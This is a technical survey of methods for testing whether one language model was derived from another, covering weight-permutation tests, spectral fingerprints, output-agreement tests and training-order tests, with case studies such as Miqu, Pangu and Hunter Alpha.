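Suppose the certified model has three hidden units with one weight each: 2, −1 and 5. The suspect's weights are 2.1, −0.8 and 4.9. The squared distance between them is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. The five other orders of the certified model's units give distances of 16.86, 17.46, 51.06, 51.66 and 68.46. The original order is the closest of the six, so $p$ = 1/6, or about 0.17. This test can't give a smaller $p$ for a model with only three units, because they have only six possible orders.

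Real layers have thousands of units, so Zhu and colleagues drew 99 random shuffles instead of trying every possible one. The smallest p-value they could get was therefore 0.01. For Llama 2 7B and Amber, a separately trained model of the same design, the p-value was 0.75, because 74 of the 99 shuffled copies of Llama 2 were at least as close to Amber as the real Llama 2 was.

If the models are independent, each rank from first to hundredth is equally likely, so a p-value of 0.01 occurs exactly 1% of the time. This holds however the second model was trained, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the deployer's account of its training.

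### The rank-correlation shortcut

Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take a million shuffled copies, each compared across billions of weights. The shortcut replaces the copies with a known distribution. For each layer, a matching algorithm pairs every hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. Let $\pi(i)$ be the partner of unit $i$ and $h$ the number of units. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing is to the original order:

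$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

If every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, $r$ is 1. For unrelated models, the pairing is random, and $r$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt h$, or 0.01 in a layer with 10,000 units. If heavy retraining left only a tenth of that layer's units recognizable and the rest paired at random, $r$ would be about 0.1, ten standard deviations above zero, and the p-value would be below $10^{-22}$.

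Because the units of each layer can be shuffled separately, the layers give independent p-values, which can be combined with Fisher's method. This method adds $-2\ln p$ over the $L$ layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. Zhu and colleagues ran the shortcut on both the weights and the units' activations, which are the numbers the units produce when the model reads a text.

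### What the test found

They applied it to 21 public models of the Llama 7B design, which form 210 pairs. The developers' documentation shows that 69 of these are related. The shuffled copies gave all 69 the lowest possible p-value, 0.01, and the shortcut gave them all p-values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can store at full precision. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as they should be.

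Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a programming model built from Llama 2, yet its next-word probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of the original Llama 7B or Amber, which each had their own starting weights. Raw distances between weights had also misled earlier researchers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that comparing each distance with the distances to shuffled copies puts them on a common scale.

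The hardest related case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model. Its developers made it by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was first trained on, and its p-value was still too small to store.

The 70-billion-weight models include Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral. The test gave a p-value below $2.2\times10^{-308}$ for Miqu and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2's p-values with two other models of the same size and design were 0.571 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.539 (Palmyra-Fin 70B). So Miqu's starting weights were not independent of Llama 2's, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that Mistral derived Miqu from Llama 2. They infer the direction from what people know about the two models, because the test is symmetric and can't tell a parent from a child, or either from a sibling.

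A small p-value does not prove that a model came from the certified run. If a developer starts two runs from the same weights, one on the declared data and one on forbidden data, the null hypothesis is false for the pair, so a small p-value would be correct even though the second model never went through the certified run. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues would prevent this, because different data would force different starting weights. Combining the layers also creates a weakness, because if a deployer copies one of 32 layers from the certified model, that layer can make the combined p-value tiny even when the other 31 are unrelated. A verifier checking for forgery should therefore look at each layer separately.

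### Reordering the units defeats the exact test

A deployer can fine-tune the certified model and then shuffle its hidden units. The shuffling takes no training and doesn't change the model's answers. The test then can't distinguish the true pair from the shuffled copies, so the p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues disguised Llama 2 7B with a related trick, which rotates the model's internal coordinates and adjusts the weights to compensate. The disguised copy answered every question identically to the original, but the shortcut gave p-values of 0.517 and 0.323 for the pair.

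The second test aligns the two models before comparing them. It relies on each hidden unit having two rows of weights, one in $G$ and one in $U$.

1. Run the same text through both models and record every unit's $G$ and $U$ activations.
2. Pair the units of the two models by their $G$ activations.
3. Pair them again, using only their $U$ activations.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two pairings.

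If one model descends from the other, both pairings match each unit to the same partner, even if the deployer has moved it. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings should be independent. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can shuffle $G$ and preserve the model's answers without shuffling $U$ in the same way.

This test has no exact p-value, because there is no proof that the two pairings are independent when the models are independent. In practice, its output behaves like a p-value. Across the 141 pairs of unrelated models, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. For every related pair, including the disguised copies, they were at most $2.2\times10^{-308}$.

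To test whether shared training data could cause a false alarm, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo 7B models on the same dataset from different starting weights. The second test gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at four checkpoints. If the four results were independent, at least one value that low would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used to train Llama 2, so they provide little evidence about two complete runs on the same data.

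The researchers also tried to defeat the test. They replaced part of one layer of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a version that had new random weights and twice as many units, then trained it to imitate the original part. They repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers. In 31 cases the value for the rebuilt part stayed at or below $10^{-174}$. The exception, at about $10^{-26}$, was the only layer where the imitation had largely failed. They did not rebuild all the layers at once, which a well-funded deployer might do.

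Because the second test does not need matching shapes, it can attribute individual layers. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32. Zhu and colleagues compared all 896 pairs of layers and accepted a match when the p-value was below $10^{-4}$, a cutoff at which chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches. All 28 layers of the small model matched layers in the large one, in order. The large model's unmatched layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have dropped every sixth layer starting with layer 11. Pruning had also cut the hidden units per layer from 14,336 to 8,192, and in the first layer the remaining units were scattered across the whole original range.

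The test matched 13 of the 16 layers in Llama 3.2 1B to layers of the large model. It found no match for layers 12 to 14, although the regular spacing of the others suggests that these three came from layers 24, 27 and 30. Pruning can evidently erase the trace in some layers but not others.

For models of a different design, the verifier first trains a stand-in of the right form to imitate each model's layer, then compares the stand-ins. This worked for GPT-2, with values of about $10^{-61}$ or lower for its relatives and 0.36 or higher for unrelated pairs.

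### Fingerprints that need no text

Both tests produce a result for a pair of models. Other methods reduce each model to a fingerprint that anyone can store and compare later without running the model.

HuRef, presented in 2024, multiplies weight matrices together so that common changes used to disguise a model's origin cancel out. One of its products is $E W_Q^{\top} W_K E^{\top}$, where $E$ turns tokens into internal states and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices, which determine the earlier tokens the model attends to. If a deployer rotates the internal state, the rotation cancels out in the product. The verifier then compares two models by taking the cosine similarity of their products.

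Zhu and colleagues found a way to evade HuRef. Models of this kind rescale every number in the internal state before each layer. A deployer can rotate the state, choose new scale factors and correct the following matrices, which keeps every answer the same but changes HuRef's products. On three of these products, Llama 2 and a copy disguised in this way scored 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, while Llama 2 and an undisguised fine-tune scored 0.99 to 1.0. The unrelated AmberChat scored 0.13, −0.01 and 0.02, so the scores did not distinguish the disguised copy from an unrelated model.

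GhostSpec and *SELF* also start from products of attention weights but keep only numbers that rotation can't change. GhostSpec uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in its main directions, and *SELF* adds eigenvalues. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) says both methods aim to recognize a designated source model after others have transformed it. It reports no error rates for either method and no attempts to evade them. Resistance to rotation would not be enough against the attack on HuRef, because uneven rescaling changes singular values. Both methods would need testing against that attack before a verifier relied on them.

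### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based the accusation on a simple fingerprint, described in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Each layer has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each type of matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then correlated the two models' curves.

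The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927 (0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output), while most other pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for the feed-forward matrices were also very similar in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, though they differed clearly between two of Alibaba's own models.

Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen2.5-14B is not, so Yoon and colleagues proposed that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer converts an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continues training it. They cited Qwen1.5-MoE, a documented case whose attention curves still resemble those of the smaller model Alibaba built it from. Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's, and they guessed that Huawei had given the mismatched tokens new random weights.

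Huawei denied that Pangu was derived from Qwen. The repository containing the analysis went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that the dispute took place in the international press, with no neutral party able to repeat the calculations.

Later measurements weaken the accusation. Chen and colleagues applied the same fingerprint to 27 pairs of models from different developers, with no shared starting point. Five pairs scored higher than 0.927, including Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B at 0.956 and Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B at 0.931. Such a curve contains little independent information because it consists of a few dozen numbers that often change smoothly with depth, and developers use similar designs and training recipes. A statistically significant correlation shows that two curves have a similar shape, but not that the models share an origin.

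The measurements also don't rule out that Huawei started from Qwen. All 20 known relatives in the study by Chen and colleagues scored at least 0.997, but they had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. If Huawei had started from Qwen and trained for that long, a score well below 0.997 would be unsurprising. Nobody had models with known parents and comparable further training to compare with Pangu's 0.927. The fingerprint gave good reason to investigate, but a test that pairs individual units would have been more informative, because a shared training recipe does not put matching units in matching positions.

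The fingerprint is also easy to manipulate. Queries and keys affect the model only through their products, so a deployer can double a layer's query weights and halve its key weights without changing any answer. Yoon and colleagues normalize each curve, which removes a factor common to all layers but not one that varies between them. A deployer can therefore scramble the curve to hide which model theirs came from. They could also choose factors that make an unrelated model's query curve follow the certified model's exactly, which is a worse problem for a certificate.

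### The spectral method of August 2026

Chen and colleagues proposed a replacement called Trace. For each weight matrix, they compute the square root of the sum of its squared singular values and track how this number changes from layer to layer. They then correlate the two models' curves and average the correlations over seven kinds of matrix.

The method is simpler than its name suggests. The sum of a matrix's squared singular values equals the sum of its squared weights, so when the weights average about zero, the result is the standard deviation used by Yoon and colleagues times a constant, which does not affect a correlation. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come largely from the three feed-forward matrices that Trace adds, or from details of the calculation. The rescaling trick should work against Trace too.

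Trace separated pairs of models that share a pre-trained base from all other pairs. The lowest score among 20 such pairs was 0.997, and the highest among 10 pairs of differently sized models from the same series was 0.930. The older fingerprint and another baseline also separated these two groups perfectly. Trace was better at telling pairs from the same series from pairs by different developers, with an AUC of 0.850 against 0.655 for the older fingerprint. AUC here is the probability that a random same-series pair scores higher than a random different-developer pair, and 0.5 is chance. This helps recognize a developer's style but is irrelevant to descent, since two sizes of Qwen have separate starting weights. The "over 110" pairs in the study are 57 real pairs and a copy of each with random noise added.

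Trace stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after quantization to 8 and 4 bits, pruning of up to 30% of the weights, and a merge of two sibling models. The only other change Chen and colleagues tested was noise, and they did not test a deployer deliberately trying to hide a model's origin.

A second measure from the same paper estimates how far a model has moved from its base. It compares the 256 main directions of each matrix in both models and averages the worst-aligned ones. The score was 0.976 after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10% of a set of 52,000 instructions, and 0.889 after they used the full set. The score could help check a company's claim that it had fine-tuned only lightly. However, quantizing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, without any training, lowered the score to 0.357, below the scores of most of the fine-tunes they tried. A verifier would have to know about the quantization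 before interpreting the score.

### modelDNA and its benchmark

The Pangu dispute was one reason Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent researchers, built modelDNA, released in July 2026. For a model of 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the file instead of 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. It combines four kinds of evidence: the standard-deviation curves, the small vectors used for scaling and offsets, the cosine similarity of sampled weights, and the largest singular values of some layers. A formula turns these into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels the evidence suggestive between 0.50 and 0.90. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed descendant.

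The benchmark has 15 models whose parentage the publishing organizations document. The tool scored 13 of these against 8 possible parents. It named the right parent all 13 times and raised no false alarm among 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.943, and the highest it gave an unrelated pair was 0.660. With samples this small, the data are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 20% and, even if all 107 pairs were independent, a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

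The scoring excluded two models that tested the tool's limits. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool reported "no match" for it and noted the differing layer counts. The other was a compressed copy in a format the tool can't fully read, but the tool still ranked the true parent first.

Nobody has published an attack on modelDNA. Bin Adil and Aamir concede that reordering or rotating a model's weights would defeat three of their four signals. The fourth, the singular values, should survive, and the tool reports the mismatch between it and the other three as a warning sign.

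| Method | Later changes tested | Errors | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | Fine-tuning, up to 750 billion tokens | None missed among 69 related pairs; false alarms set by the chosen threshold | Reordering or rotation defeats it |
| Zhu and colleagues, aligned activations | Fine-tuning, pruning, a new layer design | None missed among 69; unrelated pairs evenly spread | Survived reordering, rotation and rebuilding single layers |
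| HuRef | Fine-tuning | No overlap between 20 related and 27 unrelated pairs | Rotation with rescaling defeats it |
| Yoon and colleagues | Fine-tuning, upcycling | 5 of 27 unrelated pairs above the Pangu score | No published attack; uneven rescaling should work |
| Chen and colleagues, Trace | Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning, merging | No overlap between 20 related pairs and 37 others | Random noise only |
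| Bin Adil and Aamir | Fine-tuning, continued pre-training, merging | None missed among 13; no false alarms in 107 | No published attack |

### Taking a merge apart

For a merged model, a useful answer includes each parent's share. Even the more elaborate merging methods come close to a weighted average of the parents. modelDNA picks the positions it samples from a matrix's role and layer and not from its contents, so it reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. If $y$ is the sample from the merged model and $x_i$ are the samples from its parents, then

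$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1,$$

and the task is to find the proportions $\alpha_i$.

Fitting this directly gives nonsense, because the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and their weights are almost the same. The requirement that the proportions add up to one solves the problem, since it allows the base $x_0$ to be subtracted from everything:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \alpha_i (x_i - x_0).$$

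The right side now contains only the change each fine-tune made, and separate fine-tunes change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose two weights are 1.00 and 2.00 in the base, 1.10 and 2.00 in parent A, and 1.00 and 2.10 in parent B. If they are 1.07 and 2.03 in the merged model, it differs from the base by 0.07 and 0.03, which is 70% of A's change and 30% of B's.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked this on merges whose creators had published the recipe. Monarch-7B mixes three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. NeuralPipe-7B mixes its two parents differently at each depth, and the recovered proportions for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

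Recognizing that a model is a merge was harder than recovering the proportions. The tool measures the fraction of the best single parent's error that disappears when it fits a mixture instead. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune with no second parent can score 0.25, because adding another related model always improves the fit slightly, so the tool requires 0.30 to call a model a merge. NeuralPipe scored 0.78, but Monarch scored only 0.219 because its merging method randomly dropped some of the changes. The tool labelled Monarch ambiguous even though it had recovered the right proportions.

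The verifier also needs to list the right candidate parents. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when Monarch-7B was on the list, the fit gave it a proportion of 1.000. In an earlier trial that listed only the grandparents, one of them received 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry and not the proportions anyone used in a merge. If the company in the earlier merge example never published the uncertified parent, a verifier could not list it and might learn only that the certified model explains part of the result.

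### Distilled models

Every method here tests whether a model's weights were derived from another model's weights. A distilled student that starts from its own random weights therefore counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis, however closely it imitates its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir say that weight comparison, by construction, cannot detect distillation.

Some models with "distilled" in their names are still detectable because their training started from another model's weights. DistilGPT-2, which the second test linked to GPT-2 with a value of about $10^{-63}$, started with layers copied from GPT-2. Chen and colleagues list distillation among the changes that Trace survives, but their example compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which supplied its starting weights. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, so Trace detected a fine-tune and provided no evidence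 about the teacher.

The rebuilt Vicuna layers are a borderline case. Their weights started from new random numbers, but the second test still identified them because Zhu and colleagues had trained each layer to reproduce the original layer's output inside an otherwise unchanged model. In contrast, a student model that learns only from the teacher's final answers can arrange its internal computation in any way that produces similar answers.

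"Independent" is the right result for such a student if the question is whether its weights descend from the certified ones. But if a regulator ordered a model off the market because of a dangerous ability, comparing weights would not help find the students that had learned that ability from it.

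## Can a model's answers reveal which model it came from?

Comparing weights requires access to them, and most people who use a model see only its answers. On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a developer's name. A week later, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, announced that it was an early test build of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro. Before the announcement, some developers had guessed that Hunter Alpha came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose next model, V4, Chinese media expected in April. Hunter Alpha's answers to Reuters seemed to fit that guess. It called itself "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. It declined to name its developer, according to The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi's*.

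The answers fitted both Xiaomi and DeepSeek, but people compared them only with DeepSeek's. Even a direct statement of origin would have been weak evidence, because a deployer can train a model to give any name or put a name in the system prompt.

Observers who studied the model's behaviour disagreed. NDTV's *New AI Model Fuels Rumours About Chinese DeepSeek's Next-Gen Testing* quotes an engineer, Daniel Dewhurst, who thought its way of reasoning was probably the strongest sign that it came from DeepSeek, since "Reasoning style is hard to disguise". Umur Ozkul, who runs benchmarks, correctly concluded from its handling of tokens that it was probably not DeepSeek's V4. Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's model team, had worked on DeepSeek's R1, which might explain a similar style, though nobody has shown that it does.

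Neither man could say how often his method picks the wrong developer. Statistical tests can give an error rate, but they need a suspected parent model to compare with. V4 was not yet public, so a tester could have checked only whether Hunter Alpha descended from an older DeepSeek model.

### Counting matching words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by measuring how often the two continue a prompt with the same token. The prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues it the same way. Tests of whether a service runs particular weights are unsuitable for finding a parent model, because a fine-tuned model should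 fail them.

The tester sends the same $T$ prompts to the suspect model $g$ and the possible parent $f$, takes each model's most likely next token, and computes the share of matches:

$$\mu = \frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\}.$$

If a service picks its words at random, the tester can repeat each prompt and use the most frequent token.

Separately published base models also agree with each other, on 33% of prompts on average in one of the benchmarks. The tester therefore needs control models that have abilities similar to the suspected parent's but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. For each control, the tester measures its agreement $\mu_i$ with the suspect and runs a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions. The null hypothesis is that the suspected parent's agreement with the suspect, $\mu$, is no higher than the control's ($\mu \le \mu_i$). The tester reports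 descent only after rejecting this hypothesis for every control.

Running several comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the overall false-alarm rate, here 5%.

In an example with invented numbers, a verifier sends 1,000 prompts to a suspect service, the certified model and three controls. The suspect's next token matches the certified model's on 480 prompts.

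| Control | Matches with the suspect | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 390 | 0.00002 | 0.017 |
| B | 415 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| C | 440 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the test indicates descent. If control C had matched on 445 prompts, its p-value would have been 0.058 and the test would not have indicated descent. With 3,000 prompts and the same match rates of 48% and 44.5%, the p-value would fall to about 0.003 and the test would indicate descent again.

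The p-values measure whether the suspect agrees with the certified model more often than with the controls. Concluding that the suspect descends from the certified model requires assuming that derived models stay close to their parents and that the controls show how close an unrelated model can get. Using more prompts makes the measurement more precise but does not support either assumption.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. They used two benchmarks, one with ten well-known base models and 100 fine-tunes of them, and the other with 57 smaller base models and 383 derived ones. With 3,000 prompts, precision (the share of reported parents that were correct) was 90 to 95%, and recall (the share of derived models whose parent the test found) was 80 to 90%. On the second benchmark, increasing the number of prompts from 500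 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up small similarities between models that were not parent and child.

Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four, drawn at random, it fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which includes specialised medical and coding models. The labels are also imperfect, because Nikolić and colleagues had to infer some family relationships from names, descriptions or similar weights.

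In these trials, the test had to pick the parent from a list. A certificate verifier only has to check one suspected parent, and precision was close to 100% in a trial of that easier task. However, the wrong parents in that trial were random models from the same benchmark, and a dishonest deployer would more likely pick a substitute that resembles the certified model.

The test needed about 500 prompts instead of 3,000 when it used those on which the known models disagree most. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the deployer doesn't know the prompts or the controls and doesn't try to evade the test. They note that a deployer could add noise to the model's outputs, but they leave defences against that to others.

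### Lists of ancestors and shared mistakes

A model may have several ancestors, such as the parents of a merge or a chain of earlier fine-tunes. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces a list of likely ancestors instead of one name.

1. Measure the distance between the suspect's answers and each candidate's on every prompt.
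2. Find the candidate with the lowest average distance, relative to the others and to the random variation between prompts.
3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, 1,000 times. This shows how low the lowest value gets when no candidate is special.
4. If the real value is lower than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, move that candidate to the list and repeat with the rest. Otherwise stop.

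Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the chance that the list misses an ancestor falls to 5% or less. They collected 455 models with 135 million to 3 billion weights. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of trials and averaged 2.1 names.

The guarantee applies only to ancestors among the candidates. Step 4 tests whether all remaining candidates are equally far from the suspect, which is rarely true even of unrelated models. With enough prompts, the list should therefore start to include the closest unrelated model. The lists in the experiments were short, so this was not a problem there, but Qiu and colleagues drew the unrelated candidates at random.

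*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording don't matter. (This is not the Zhang team that built IRIS.) It selects questions on which the source model picks the same wrong option even when the options are reordered, prefers it by a wide margin, and shares it as rarely as possible with an unrelated model. The score is the share of these wrong options that the suspect model also picks. The method resembles Fang and colleagues' use of half-remembered facts to identify hosted models.

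In an example with Alibaba's Qwen models, selecting the questions made it easier to tell a fine-tune from an unrelated model. On 40 random questions, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent's choice 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is the number expected from random guessing among four options.

Across 770 pairs of models from 56 public checkpoints, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It detected 93.5% in a separate trial with 1,260 pairs and varied deployment settings. The tester needs the source model's token probabilities but only text from the suspect model. Stemma assumes, as do Nikolić and colleagues, that the deployer does not try to evade the test.

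### False matches from shared training data

Two models can give the same answers because one came from the other or because both learned from the same texts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with Pythia, a family of research models whose training data are public. One version of Pythia 1.4B learned from a large text collection called the Pile, and another learned, in a separate run, from the same collection with duplicate documents removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often several models' next tokens matched the first version's.

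| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune for chat | Derived | 82.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed | Separate run on nearly the same data | 79.8% |
| A fine-tune on software documentation | Derived | 77.1% |
| Ten control models | Unrelated | 48.8 to 64.5% |

The separate run agreed with Pythia 1.4B more often than one of its true descendants did. A z-test against the controls gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separate runs, so the agreement test would wrongly indicate descent with high confidence.

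Kuditipudi and colleagues used passages from the Pile as prompts, which probably raised the agreement between models trained on it. But the same pattern appears in the results of Nikolić and colleagues, who used ordinary prompts. In their tests, the two versions of the smaller Pythia 410M agreed on 62% of prompts, almost double the average for separate base models.

Specially crafted prompts can fail in the same way. ProFLingo, another fingerprinting method, searches for prompts that draw a particular reply from one model and then tries them on others. When the prompts came from version 0.1 of Mistral 7B, version 0.2 gave the expected replies 70% of the time, more often than any fine-tune of version 0.1, although Kuditipudi and colleagues regard the two versions as independent.

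This is a serious weakness for a certificate because a developer could train one model on clean data for the verifier and another on the same data plus some forbidden documents. The agreement test would probably mistake the second model for a fine-tune of the first. Stemma's questions might do better, but both models could still give the same wrong answer if they learned it from the shared data. Stemma's screening removes such questions only if the unrelated model it uses had seen similar data.

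Distillation can also make two models' answers agree more often, even if the models share no weights. That could help a regulator looking for models distilled from a dangerous one, but it is a drawback for a verifier checking whether the weights came from the certified run.

### Traces of the training order

Later training examples partly overwrite what a language model remembers of earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore compare language models to palimpsests, parchments that were scraped and written on again but often kept traces of the older text. *Hubble* (2025) reports separate evidence from a set of models for studying memorization. The researchers planted passages in the training data at different stages, and the models remembered the later passages better than the earlier ones.

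A model retains a faint record of the order in which it saw its training data. Two runs on the same documents in different orders leave different records, so a test for the order can distinguish models that an agreement test cannot.

The tester draws a random sample of $n$ training excerpts $x_i$ and looks up the position $t_i$ at which each appeared in the run. The next step is to obtain the probability $\mu_\beta(x_i)$ that the suspect model assigns to each excerpt. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists:

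$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log\mu_\beta(x_i)\},\{t_i\}\big).$$

If the suspect model descends from the run, later excerpts should have slightly higher probabilities and $\phi$ should be positive. Otherwise, $\phi$ should be close to zero.

**Why the p-values are exact.** Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so every order is equally likely. If the suspect has no connection to the run, the order the developer drew is no more likely than any other to fit the suspect's probabilities well. The tester can therefore rank the real value of $\phi$ among values from reshuffled positions, just as the exact weight test ranks a model among shuffled copies of itself. The p-value is exact whatever the documents contain, even if the suspect was trained on exactly the same ones.

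The tester doesn't have to do the reshuffling, because the standard deviation of $\rho$ for unrelated lists is about $1/\sqrt n$, as in the weight test's shortcut. A p-value of $10^{-8}$ requires a correlation about 5.6 standard deviations above zero, so

$$n \approx \left(\frac{5.6}{\rho}\right)^2.$$

Kuditipudi and colleagues found correlations mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. The tester needs about 3,100 excerpts at a correlation of 0.1, about 310,000 at 0.01, and about 31 million at 0.001.

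Much of the noise comes from the texts themselves, because a legal boilerplate clause is easier to predict than a poem. The tester can reduce this noise by dividing each text's probability by the probability an independent reference model $\mu_0$ assigns it, and using $\log(\mu_\beta(x_i)/\mu_0(x_i))$ in the statistic. In one trial on Pythia 6.9B with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference. It fell to $8\times10^{-20}$ with a Pythia model of the same size, trained on nearly the same data in another order, and was $2.5\times10^{-6}$ with a Pythia model of only 410 million weights. A developer could therefore train a small reference model instead of repeating the full run.

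### Which runs the test can tell apart

The palimpsest test separated the two versions of Pythia 1.4B. The original had a p-value of about $10^{-23}$ when tested against its own training order and 0.15 when tested against the other version's. The version trained on data with duplicates removed had a p-value of $5\times10^{-23}$ against its own order and 0.96 against the original's.

The test also exposed an apparent labelling error in Pythia 2.8B-deduped, a model researchers widely use to study how training works. According to its documentation, the model was trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. The test found no sign of the training order for that dataset (p = 0.91) but a very strong sign of the order for the Pile with duplicates ($p \approx 10^{-60}$). Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the published description is probably wrong.

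Unlike a comparison of weights, the palimpsest test can also distinguish two runs that started from the same random weights, as long as they used their training data in different orders.

The test can't distinguish between runs that used the same data order. The Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights trained on the full Pile all match the same list of positions, with p-values from about $10^{-23}$ to $10^{-184}$. A match ties a model to an ordering of the data. Normally only one run uses a given ordering, but a developer could reuse it to make another model appear to descend from that run.

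The order must also be fixed before anyone sees the suspect's probabilities. Otherwise a dishonest developer could sort the documents by those probabilities and present the result as the training order. Liu and Sharma's training logs would prevent this, as would Choi and colleagues' seed rule, which derives the order from the dataset.

### How much fine-tuning the trace survives

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models derived from Pythia or from OLMo, a model family with open training data, in sizes from about 1 to 12 billion weights. Their developers had used supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, or averaging of several fine-tunes. According to the paper's summary, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases, but the detailed results contain seven exceptions, four from Pythia and three from OLMo. All the OLMo p-values were below 1 in 10,000.

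The four Pythia exceptions have only 1.4 billion weights. In three of them, fine-tuning raised the prediction error on the original training text from about 3 in the base models to between 4.5 and 5.6. Kuditipudi and colleagues interpret this as a large loss of quality in exchange for evading detection. But a model that predicts general text badly may be good enough for a deployer who needs only a narrow customer-service bot.

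Further pre-training weakened the trace slowly. The data order of a Pythia 6.9B checkpoint from step 70,000 was still detectable in the checkpoint from step 140,000, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$. For the first OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was detectable after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$. In a later version, trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, detection took four times as many query tokens and gave a weaker result, with a p-value below $10^{-4}$. Larger models retained more of the order than smaller ones, which is encouraging for frontier models, although nobody outside the companies has the data to check.

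### Testing with text alone

Many services return text without probabilities, but a tester can still estimate them by sending the first 16 tokens of a training excerpt and checking whether the model's next token matches the one in the excerpt. One sample per excerpt gives only a yes or no, but across 3 million excerpts this was enough to detect OLMo 7B with a p-value of 0.00016. Four samples per excerpt lowered the p-value to $5.6\times10^{-7}$.

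Sometimes the tester can't query the model and has only published text, such as the posts of a suspected bot. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this situation.

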